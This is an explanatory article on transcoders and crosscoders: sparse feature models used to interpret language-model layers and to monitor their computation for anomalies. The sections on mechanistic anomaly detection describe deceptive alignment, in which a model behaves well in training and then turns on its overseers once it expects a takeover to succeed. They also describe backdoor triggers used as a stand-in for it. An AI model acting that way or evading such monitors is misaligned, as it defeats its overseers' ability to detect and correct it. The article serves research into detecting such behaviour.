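# Transcoders and Crosscoders for Monitoring Neural Network Computation

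## Sparse features and the task of monitoring a network

Transcoders and crosscoders are small auxiliary models that researchers train to reproduce parts of a neural network's internal activity. Both describe that activity through features, which are learned units that often match something a person can name, such as Polish surnames. Only a few features are active at a time. A transcoder predicts one layer's output from its input. A crosscoder uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activity of several layers at once, or of two different networks. Both tools come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network arrives at its outputs from its weights and internal activity. Researchers now also want to monitor networks by running these tools alongside them and raising an alarm when the internal computation looks wrong.

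### One token through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, such as "Barack", the model first looks up a vector called the embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and perhaps tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. An activation is any vector that the network computes at one place for one token, so the residual stream at a given depth is an activation.

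The transformer then passes the token through a series of blocks, each of which makes two additions. If x is the residual stream at the start of a block, the block computes

m = x + Attention(x, streams of earlier tokens)

next x = m + MLP(m)

Attention copies information from the residual stream of one token into the stream of another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a hidden layer, which typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to bring it back to the size of the stream.

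Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last block, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities. A model with no blocks can learn to give "Obama" a high score after "Barack", because that depends only on which token tends to follow which. Predictions that depend on tokens before the current one need attention. Most of the paper leaves out MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues had found much harder to understand.

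### Why single neurons looked unreadable

An MLP layer is hard to interpret one neuron at a time because the texts on which a neuron fires often have no common theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

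The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was usually zero, it also stored others, using directions that were no longer at right angles.

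A two-dimensional example shows why that can be useful. Five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, can each represent a feature. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of about 0.31, and the other two features get negative readings, which a ReLU removes. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU removes the false readings too and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features with one inactive feature between them are both active, the final reading is 0.31 for the inactive feature and zero for both active ones. Such errors are rare if features rarely coincide, so the network can represent five features instead of two with only occasional mistakes.

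Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition but gave up, partly because a neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. Their toy calculation has a single neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

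### What a sparse autoencoder does, and where it stops

Bricken and colleagues instead untangled the activations afterwards, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE takes an activation x, works out how strongly each of a large set of features is active, and rebuilds x from those strengths:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature, and D is the decoder matrix, with one column per feature; b and c are constant offsets. The number fᵢ is the activation strength of feature i, and column i of D is the direction which that feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training looks for the matrices and offsets that minimise

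‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty: every unit of feature activity costs λ. Without the penalty, a wide enough SAE could copy x exactly and reveal nothing, for example with one feature for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. The columns of D also have to keep a fixed length, since otherwise training could dodge the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the columns. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction, and no setting avoids the trade-off. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. Whether networks need this untangling at all is now in dispute, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in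 the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons as sparse a basis as SAE features, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons.

A more immediate limit of SAEs for monitoring is that an SAE describes the network's state at one place but not how the network gets from there to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. Suppose one SAE reads the residual stream before an MLP layer and another reads it afterwards, and an experiment on one sentence shows that a "Polish surnames" feature before the layer caused some feature after it to fire. We might then ask whether English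 surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without the later one firing. The two SAEs aren't enough to answer these questions, because the connection between them runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and changes with every input.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different training target. It reads an MLP layer's input and is trained to predict the layer's output, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. Crosscoders, as described by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, let one feature read from and write to many layers, so a concept that persists through ten layers counts as one feature. Neither method is guaranteed to reveal the network's mechanism. A transcoder, for example, may predict a layer's output accurately without computing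 it in the same way (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026).

### The monitoring task

Erik, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes a monitoring task that involves a network, a set of trusted inputs on which the network is assumed to behave normally, and a stream of untrusted inputs that mixes unlabeled normal and anomalous cases. The monitor gives each untrusted input x a score s(x), computed from what the network does with x, and flags x when the score exceeds a threshold t. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, add a realistic restriction that the defender has the network's weights but knows nothing about its training data or training procedure. The defender can set t without any anomalous examples by holding back some trusted inputs and choosing the value that only,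 say, 1% of their scores exceed.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a simple score of this kind. Its models answer questions correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic errors when it names Bob. For each question, the detector collects the outputs of probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) at every layer into one vector v. It fits a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to Alice's easy questions, and scores a new case by its Mahalanobis distance, √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)). This is the distance from the average trusted case, with more weight on directions in which trusted cases vary little. The detector must then distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both sets are harder than the questions used for fitting, so a detector can fail by flagging questions because they are difficult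 rather than because the prompt names Bob.

Two measures of success recur in this literature. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the monitor flags. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose five normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four bad ones score 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The bad input scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs of one bad and one normal input, so the AUROC is 0.9. A threshold of 0.45 catches all four bad inputs but also flags one of the five normal ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but misses two of the four bad inputs.

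AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are bad. A monitor that catches every bad request at a false positive rate of 1% also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. For rare failures, the most important measure is how many bad cases the monitor catches at a very low false positive rate, and two monitors with the same AUROC can differ a lot on this measure.

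What a monitor can do also depends on what its builders have in advance. If they have only trusted inputs, they can flag anything that differs from them. This requires no examples of the failure, but many unusual inputs are harmless. If they have labelled examples of a particular behaviour, such as honest and deceptive answers, they can train a classifier on activations or features to recognise it. This is ordinary supervised learning, so it offers little assurance about behaviours that nobody labelled. If they have two versions of a model, such as before and after further training, they can train a crosscoder on both and look for features that belong mainly to one. This comparison points investigators to what the further training changed, which might include behaviour that someone has hidden, but it does not assess individual inputs.

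### A diamond in a vault

Flagging without labels raises the question of what should count as unusual. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed an influential answer called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with an example in which cameras watch a diamond in a vault and a machine-learning system predicts very well what they will show over the next hour. The owner could choose a security plan by picking one for which the system predicts video of the diamond in place. Some plans lead to that video because the diamond stays where it is, but others do so because a thief has tampered with the cameras or left a fake behind. The predicted video is the same in both cases, so inspecting it won't separate the good plans from the bad.

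ARC proposes examining how the predictor arrives at the picture. ARC would first collect cases in which the diamond actually stayed put, and find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why it predicts a steady image in those cases. The explanation might be that the model represents light reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. The monitor would then check whether that explanation also covers each new prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays steady only because the thief made a copy that reflects light in the same way. The normal explanation no longer applies, so the monitor should flag the case.

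In ARC's more general version, f(x) is some numerical property of the model's output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will look safe, and E[f] is its average over a trusted training set. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted set and how much comes from something new. This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, because the model may process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way or an unusual input in the normal way.

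*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has a much smaller example. A circuit takes three numbers a, b and c, and outputs 1 if b is at least as large as both a and c, which happens about a third of the time, or if a equals c, which almost never happens. It outputs 1 on (3, 9, 5) for the first reason and on (7, 2, 7) for the second, so a record of the outputs alone doesn't show which reason applied.

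The case for examining the reasons behind a model's outputs is strongest where people can't check the outputs or can't safely wait for a bad one. ARC's main worry beyond the vault is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal, then turns on its overseers once it expects to succeed. The system's developers would have no earlier examples of the betrayal to train a classifier on. But the system's belief that a takeover would now work should help produce its output, which it didn't do in training. ARC hopes that a monitor could detect this difference, so that the developers can shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. It concedes that this may not be enough in some high-stakes settings, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or people may be unable to supervise the flagged cases adequately. The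 monitor only has to detect that the mechanism is new, without explaining it in human-readable terms, so its task is much less demanding than full interpretability.

Models that deceive in this way naturally are hard to obtain, so most experiments use backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when a trigger is present. Keenan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that can answer "airplane" either because the picture contains an airplane or because someone has added a checkerboard pattern. The experimenter knows which inputs carry the trigger, so scoring a detector is easy. But backdoors are an imperfect stand-in because a backdoored model was trained to misbehave, whereas the feared deceptive model would misbehave without ever having done so during training. Erik points out that this difference may change which detection methods apply.

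A harder problem for the proposal is that good behaviour can also have new reasons. Suppose the trusted cases include no attempted robberies, and the AI then stops a thief with a clever defence. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, so a sensitive detector could flag the defence just as it would flag a tampered camera. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence succeeds, the diamond's safety explains both readings, whereas a thief would have to fake each one separately. To use this difference, a detector needs a precise notion of "explanation", which ARC was still looking for when it made the suggestion.

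There is no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism, so practical detectors use proxies, such as the distance between a new activation and the trusted ones. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the network produced its output for a different reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all the models and tasks they tested.

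## Transcoders: reproducing one layer with sparse features

A transcoder approximates one MLP layer with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Let x be the vector that enters the layer and y = MLP(x) the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. (Most models rescale the stream just before the layer, and x is the rescaled vector.) The transcoder computes

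f = σ(Ex + b)

ŷ = Df + c

where σ is an activation function, in the simplest version ReLU. Row i of E is feature i's encoder vector eᵢ, and column i of D is its decoder vector dᵢ. Dunefsky and colleagues, who gave transcoders their first thorough test after others had floated the idea, trained them to minimise

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

while the language model's own weights stayed fixed.

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target. An SAE for the same layer is trained to reconstruct the layer's output y from y itself. A transcoder is trained to predict y from the layer's input x, so each of its features links a pattern in the input to a change in the output.

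This difference also affects how training starts. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) follow the usual practice of initializing an SAE's D as the transpose of E, so that the SAE roughly reproduces its input from the start. A transcoder isn't trained to reproduce its input, so they initialize its D at zero, which means it gives the same output for every input at first.

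### A worked example

Take a layer whose input and output both have two dimensions, and a transcoder with three features:

f_A = ReLU(x₁ − 1)

f_B = ReLU(x₂ − 2)

f_C = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2.5)

On the input (2, 1) their strengths are 1, 0 and 0.5. Let A's decoder vector be (1, 0), let C's be (0, 2), and let c be zero. B is inactive, so its decoder vector makes no difference. The transcoder's output is

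1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (1, 1)

If the true MLP output is (1.2, 1.0), the transcoder's output of (1, 1) is off by 0.2 in the first coordinate and exact in the second. The squared error is 0.04, about 1.6% of the true output's squared length of 1.44 + 1 = 2.44. An SAE on the layer's input would have to reconstruct that input, (2, 1), so the same output of (1, 1) would have a squared error of 1, or 20% of the target's squared length of 5.

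Papers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the transcoder's average squared error divided by the error from always predicting the layer's mean output. It is 0 for a perfect transcoder and 1 for one that does no better than predicting the mean.

### Keeping the number of active features small

The sparsity penalty λ Σ fᵢ is called an L1 penalty. It depends on how strong the features are, but researchers want to limit the number of active features, whose average per token they call L0. The penalty also weakens the features that stay active. In the example, only A contributes to the first coordinate, where the true value is 1.2. If training could set A's strength freely, the best strength f would minimise (1.2 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1.2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best strength is 1, so the penalty alone could account for the missing 0.2.

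TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the K largest strengths for each token, setting the rest to zero. With K = 1, the example keeps only A, the output becomes (1, 0) and the squared error rises to 1.04, or 43% of the true output's squared length. TopK lets researchers choose the sparsity directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. But every token gets the same number of features, even when fewer would be enough.

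BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the largest K × B strengths across a batch of B tokens. Suppose K = 1 and the batch holds the example token, with strengths 1, 0 and 0.5, and another token with strengths 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The two largest strengths are 1 and 0.5, so the example token keeps both of its active features and the other token keeps none. A token's features would then depend on the other tokens in the batch, which would be inconvenient for a monitor. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Gemma Scope 2* by giving each feature a fixed threshold after training that leaves roughly the same features active.

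JumpReLU learns such thresholds during training. It sets a feature to zero if its value is below the threshold and otherwise leaves the value alone. A threshold of 0.4 would leave C's strength in the example at 0.5, whereas lowering C's bias by 0.4 under an ordinary ReLU would cut the strength to 0.1. JumpReLU can therefore silence weak features without shrinking strong ones. Its penalty can count active features directly, but a count doesn't respond to tiny changes in a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training has to use an approximate one. McDougall and colleagues also replace the plain count with

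λ (2/L*) (n − L*)²

where n is the number of active features and L* is the number they are aiming for.

The choice of activation function seems to matter less than one might expect. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from five organisations, compared the options on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. TopK and JumpReLU did about equally well for single-layer transcoders. ReLU and JumpReLU need careful tuning, and TopK tends to leave many dead features, which never activate.

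Weak activations remain hard to interpret under any of these schemes. Quirke and colleagues give the example of a TopK transcoder feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, that fires inside documentation strings in Python code when it is strong and in unrelated text when it is weak. To keep features from carrying information in their strength, they forced every active feature to a strength of exactly 1. The average feature became easier to interpret, but the transcoder disrupted the model's predictions more. Some features also began to fire very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, with no clear meaning. When features were weighted by how often they fire, the ordinary transcoders were slightly more interpretable. Quirke and colleagues suspect that training to remove the uninterpretable information only moves it elsewhere. A feature's label may hold only above some strength,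 so anyone using the feature for monitoring has to check where the label applies.

### Skip connections

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output:

ŷ = Df + Wx + c

This design, called a skip transcoder, gets around a limit on what a few active features can do. As long as the same features stay active, a plain transcoder's output changes linearly with its input, through the matrix formed by summing dᵢeᵢᵀ over the active features. With 32 active features, that matrix has rank at most 32, so the output can change in at most 32 independent directions. A real MLP layer with hundreds of dimensions usually responds in many more. The rank of W isn't limited by the number of active features, so W can reproduce whatever part of the layer's behaviour is close to linear while the features reproduce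 the rest.

In the worked example, a W with 0.1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere would add 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the first coordinate and remove the error completely. But this 0.2 would not come from any feature, so a person reading the list of active features would not see its source.

Skip connections reliably reduce reconstruction error, as McDougall and colleagues found on Google's Gemma 3 models and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's group found on GPT-2. It is less clear that skip connections help people trace a computation through the network. On GPT-2, the group replaced all the MLP layers with transcoders at once and measured how much of the influence on the output they could trace back to the input tokens rather than to the transcoders' errors. Skip transcoders mostly did slightly worse on this measure than plain ones, and the group suspects this is because the linear path passes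 on errors from earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues, however, needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence when they used skip connections, though they show this for only one prompt on Gemma 3 1B.

### Connections that can be read from the weights

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders mainly to determine how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it on all inputs, not just the one under study. They couldn't do this with two SAEs.

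Let j be a feature of a transcoder in some later layer, and let x′ be the residual stream that enters that layer. If j is active, the ReLU passes its value through unchanged, so its strength is

eⱼ · x′ + bⱼ

The stream x′ is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so an earlier MLP layer with output y contributes eⱼ · y. If that layer's transcoder is accurate, ŷ can stand in for y:

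eⱼ · y ≈ eⱼ · (Σ fᵢdᵢ + c) = Σ fᵢ (eⱼ · dᵢ) + eⱼ · c

Feature i therefore contributes fᵢ × (eⱼ · dᵢ). Only the strength fᵢ depends on the input. Researchers can compute eⱼ · dᵢ once from the weights of the two transcoders, without running the model.

Suppose a later feature has the encoder vector (0.5, 1). Its connection from A is (0.5, 1) · (1, 0) = 0.5, and its connection from C is (0.5, 1) · (0, 2) = 2. On the input (2, 1), A has strength 1 and C has strength 0.5, so A contributes 0.5 and C contributes 1. On the input (3, −1), A has strength 2 and C is inactive, so A contributes 1 and C contributes nothing. The connections are the same for both inputs.

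Two SAEs provide no such fixed number. If someone using transcoders finds that the Polish surnames feature drives a later feature, they can look up whether an English surnames feature has a similar connection, even if no example sentence contains an English surname.

The split relies on approximations, and it is only as accurate as the transcoder's match to the layer. The rescaling before each layer divides the stream by a number that varies with the input, but Dunefsky and colleagues treat that number as a constant. They treat attention similarly. An attention head multiplies the information it moves by a fixed matrix and by a score for how much one token attends to another. The method can trace information through the matrix, but it takes the score as given, so it can't show why the head attended to that token. A strong connection also has no effect on inputs where the earlier feature is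 inactive.

A related method shows what an early feature responds to without using example text. Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with every token embedding in the vocabulary and list the tokens with the highest scores. They call this a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature evidently responds to Eastern European surnames.

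They then tested whether connections and de-embeddings are enough to work out what an unknown feature does. They picked random features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and tried to interpret them without reading any of the text on which they fired. For one of them, the strongest contributions from the current token came from features whose de-embeddings were semicolons. The previous token contributed through a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967, the token before that through a surname feature, and a token a few places further back through a feature for an opening bracket. They guessed that the unknown feature fires on semicolons inside citations. When they then checked the text, its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is a good result for a blind test, but a handful of cases in a small model can't show how often the approach would work.

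### The first comparison with autoencoders

To test whether transcoders give anything up in exchange for these connections, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, language models with roughly 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each transcoder and SAE had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 for GPT-2 small and 65,536 for Pythia-1.4B, and was trained on 60 million tokens of web text.

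To measure fidelity, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the layer's real output with the reconstruction and recorded how much the model's next-token loss increased. They repeated this for different values of λ to compare transcoders and SAEs at the same sparsity. The transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen as models got larger. But the SAEs were at a disadvantage, because both methods used the learning rate that had worked best for transcoders in a search.

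To compare interpretability, they took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both from layer 15 of Pythia-410M and closely matched in sparsity and fidelity. They shuffled the features and judged each one from the texts on which it fired most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. A difference of three means little in samples this small, so the two seem about equally interpretable. More suggestively, 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

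Dunefsky and colleagues' most detailed case study examined how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where it gives higher probability to endings later than 37. Earlier researchers had traced much of this ability to the MLP in layer 10 and studied it neuron by neuron. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and looked for the layer 10 features whose strength varied most. The most variable features each responded to starting years in a certain range and raised the logits of the years after it.

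They then asked how many features it takes to reproduce the behaviour. They kept only the k most variable features, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones. They did the same with the layer's neurons. Below 24 features, the transcoder matched the neurons' performance with far fewer units. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raised all the year tokens by a similar amount, and performance recovered when they removed it. Even the full transcoder didn't quite match the original model, but the study still gives a short, readable account of most of the behaviour.

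Transcoders' advantage over neurons may not hold in general. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, from Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, matched the way small changes in a layer's input alter its output. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. Nearly all of the match they achieved came from features that were each effectively a single neuron.

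### Are transcoders better than autoencoders?

Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison with SAEs on a larger scale and concluded firmly in favor of skip transcoders. They trained on 8 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as Dunefsky and colleagues, and used TopK throughout. They automated the judging with a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which read 40 examples on which a feature fired, wrote an explanation of the feature, and then used that explanation to classify new examples. In the "fuzzing" version of this task, it judged whether the highlighted tokens in a text were ones on which the feature fires, and guessing would score 50%.

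| Model | K | Fuzzing score: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
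| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Transcoders of both kinds scored 4 to 15 points higher than SAEs on interpretability in every test Paulo and colleagues ran. The explanations of transcoder features also held up better on examples where the feature fired weakly.

Only the skip transcoders beat the SAEs on fidelity. Paulo and colleagues also trained plain transcoders on Pythia-160M, and these increased the model's loss more than the SAEs did. They also explained roughly two to three percentage points less of the variance in every layer tested after the first. This would be expected if SAEs benefit from receiving the same activations they have to reconstruct, but it conflicts with the earlier finding that plain transcoders match or beat SAEs. Training problems may explain part of the conflict. The plain transcoder with 64 active features increased the loss more than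 the one with 32, although extra features should help, so at least one of those runs may have gone badly.

The Gemma comparison is also somewhat suspect, because its SAEs were probably a weak baseline. An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, here the layer's output, yet these explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in it, while the skip transcoders explained 67% to 82%. On Pythia-160M, the SAEs explained at least 76%.

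Two experiments from 2026 are easier to interpret, because they hold more constant or have a known right answer. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs with identical architectures and training set-ups on FLUX.1, an image-generation model, at three depths in each of its image and text streams. In all six cases, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs at the same L0, or modestly better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a language model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than an SAE's, and the average similarity of its decoder vectors to the true ones was about 53% higher. This design favours the transcoder, because the layer it imitates has the same form as the transcoder. An ordinary MLP layer may not break down so neatly into a few vectors.

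There is good evidence that transcoder features are at least as interpretable as those of SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and that transcoders lose little or no fidelity in comparison. Paulo and colleagues recommend that researchers switch. The one drawback they see is that a transcoder covers only one component, while SAEs can work directly on the residual stream. They point out that adding the identity matrix to W turns a skip transcoder into a model of the residual stream after the layer. But its features would still describe only what that layer added.

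### Open sets of trained transcoders

Anyone building a monitor on transcoders can start from public ones. The most extensive collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025. It covers the Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Every layer of each model has transcoders with about 16,000 and about 260,000 features, at target L0s of 10 and 100. For four layers per model, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, the options also include a size of about 65,000 features and target L0s of 50 and 150. In the 27-billion-parameter model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

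McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without skip connections. They also adapted each transcoder to the chat version of its model by training it further on conversations, with user prompts from public datasets and responses from the Gemma models themselves. This is useful for monitoring because people mostly deploy chat models. The release includes crosscoders for the same four layers and, for the two smallest models, cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers. The team nonetheless says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

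mwhanna's *Qwen-3 Transcoders* collection covers five models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The transcoders use ReLU and have 163,840 features per layer, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used them to study whether models plan ahead. They work with circuit-tracer, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) that finds which features contributed to an output. bluelightai (2025) released a separate collection of cross-layer transcoders for the 0.6B and 1.7B base models. Paulo and colleagues released their skip transcoders for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

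Transcoder sets are large. The residual stream in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions, so a transcoder with 163,840 features has about 840 million weights in its encoder and decoder together. A set covering all 36 layers has about 30 billion, more than seven times as many as the language model itself. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* recommends 3 terabytes of disk space for repeating its experiments. Only a few features fire on each token, so decoding takes little compute, but a monitor that covered every layer would still have to run every encoder on every token.

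## Crosscoders: one set of features for many layers

A transcoder describes what one layer adds to the residual stream, but most of what the stream contains at any depth was already there a layer earlier. A concept that the network detects early can stay in the stream for many layers, and an SAE at each of those layers has to learn it again. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network in which two features are present from some layer onwards. The MLPs two and three layers later combine them into a third feature, and all three are still present one layer after that. An ideal description would need only three features, but separate SAEs at these five layers would need 13 (five copies of each of the first two and three copies of the third). A causal diagram of these 13 features would consist mostly of arrows from one copy to the next.

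Researchers can try to match the copies after training. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that compares the decoder vectors of one layer's SAE with the encoder vectors of another's to find the best pairing. But SAE training is partly random, so two SAEs may divide the same information differently and leave no clean pairs.

Another option is to train one SAE on all layers together. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), researchers expected many features to be active at several layers, because the stream changes fairly little from one layer to the next. But on individual prompts, a much larger share of features than expected were active at only one layer. One possible reason is that the SAE gives each feature a single direction, while the network may represent the same concept in different directions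 at different layers.

Crosscoders allow for this by giving each feature a separate direction at every layer. It counts as the same feature throughout because it is active on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues had a second use in mind. Successive MLP layers all add to the same residual stream, so a network with more layers than it needs could split the computation of one feature between two of them. An SAE on either layer's output would then capture only part of the feature, whereas a crosscoder could recover all of it.

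### The equations

Let aₗ be the activation at layer l for one token. A crosscoder computes a single vector of feature strengths from all the layers, then reconstructs each layer from that vector:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

Each layer has its own encoder matrix Eₗ, decoder matrix Dₗ and offset cₗ. Column i of Dₗ is dᵢₗ, the direction that feature i adds at layer l. Training minimises

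Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖)

averaged over many tokens. The same equations work for two models instead of several layers, with l then standing for the model.

In a small example, two layers have two dimensions each, with activations a₁ = (2, 0) and a₂ = (0, 3). A feature has encoder vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) and a bias of −0.5, so its strength is 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2. If its decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) and the offsets are zero, the crosscoder reconstructs both activations exactly, even though they point in perpendicular directions.

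### Why the penalty adds up the decoder norms

Including the norms ‖dᵢₗ‖ in the penalty means that training can't lower it just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. Bricken and colleagues' SAEs prevented this by fixing the length of the decoder columns, but in a crosscoder, fixed lengths would force every feature to write equally strongly to every layer. Multiplying strength by norm lets a feature be large at one layer and absent from another.

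Adding the decoder norms at different layers ensures that merging features across layers does not by itself lower the penalty. In the example, the sum gives a penalty of 2λ × (1 + 1.5) = 5λ. Two separate SAE features with decoder vectors of length 1 would need strengths of 2 and 3, so their total penalty would also be 5λ. Treating all of a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector and using its length, √(Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖²), would give a penalty of only 2λ × √(1 + 2.25), or about 3.6λ. A crosscoder trained with that penalty could get a lower loss than a set of SAEs without describing any layer better.

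The two norms also lead to different features. Suppose a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 at one layer, and training could add a vector of length 0.1 at another. This would raise the penalty per unit of strength by 0.1 with the sum, but by only 0.005 with the joint length. The joint length therefore does little to stop a feature from spreading a small amount of weight across every layer. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report the corresponding effect for crosscoders trained on two models, where only the sum produces features that belong to a single model.

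Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features, so it may be preferable when researchers don't need to find layer-specific features or compare losses with those of SAEs.

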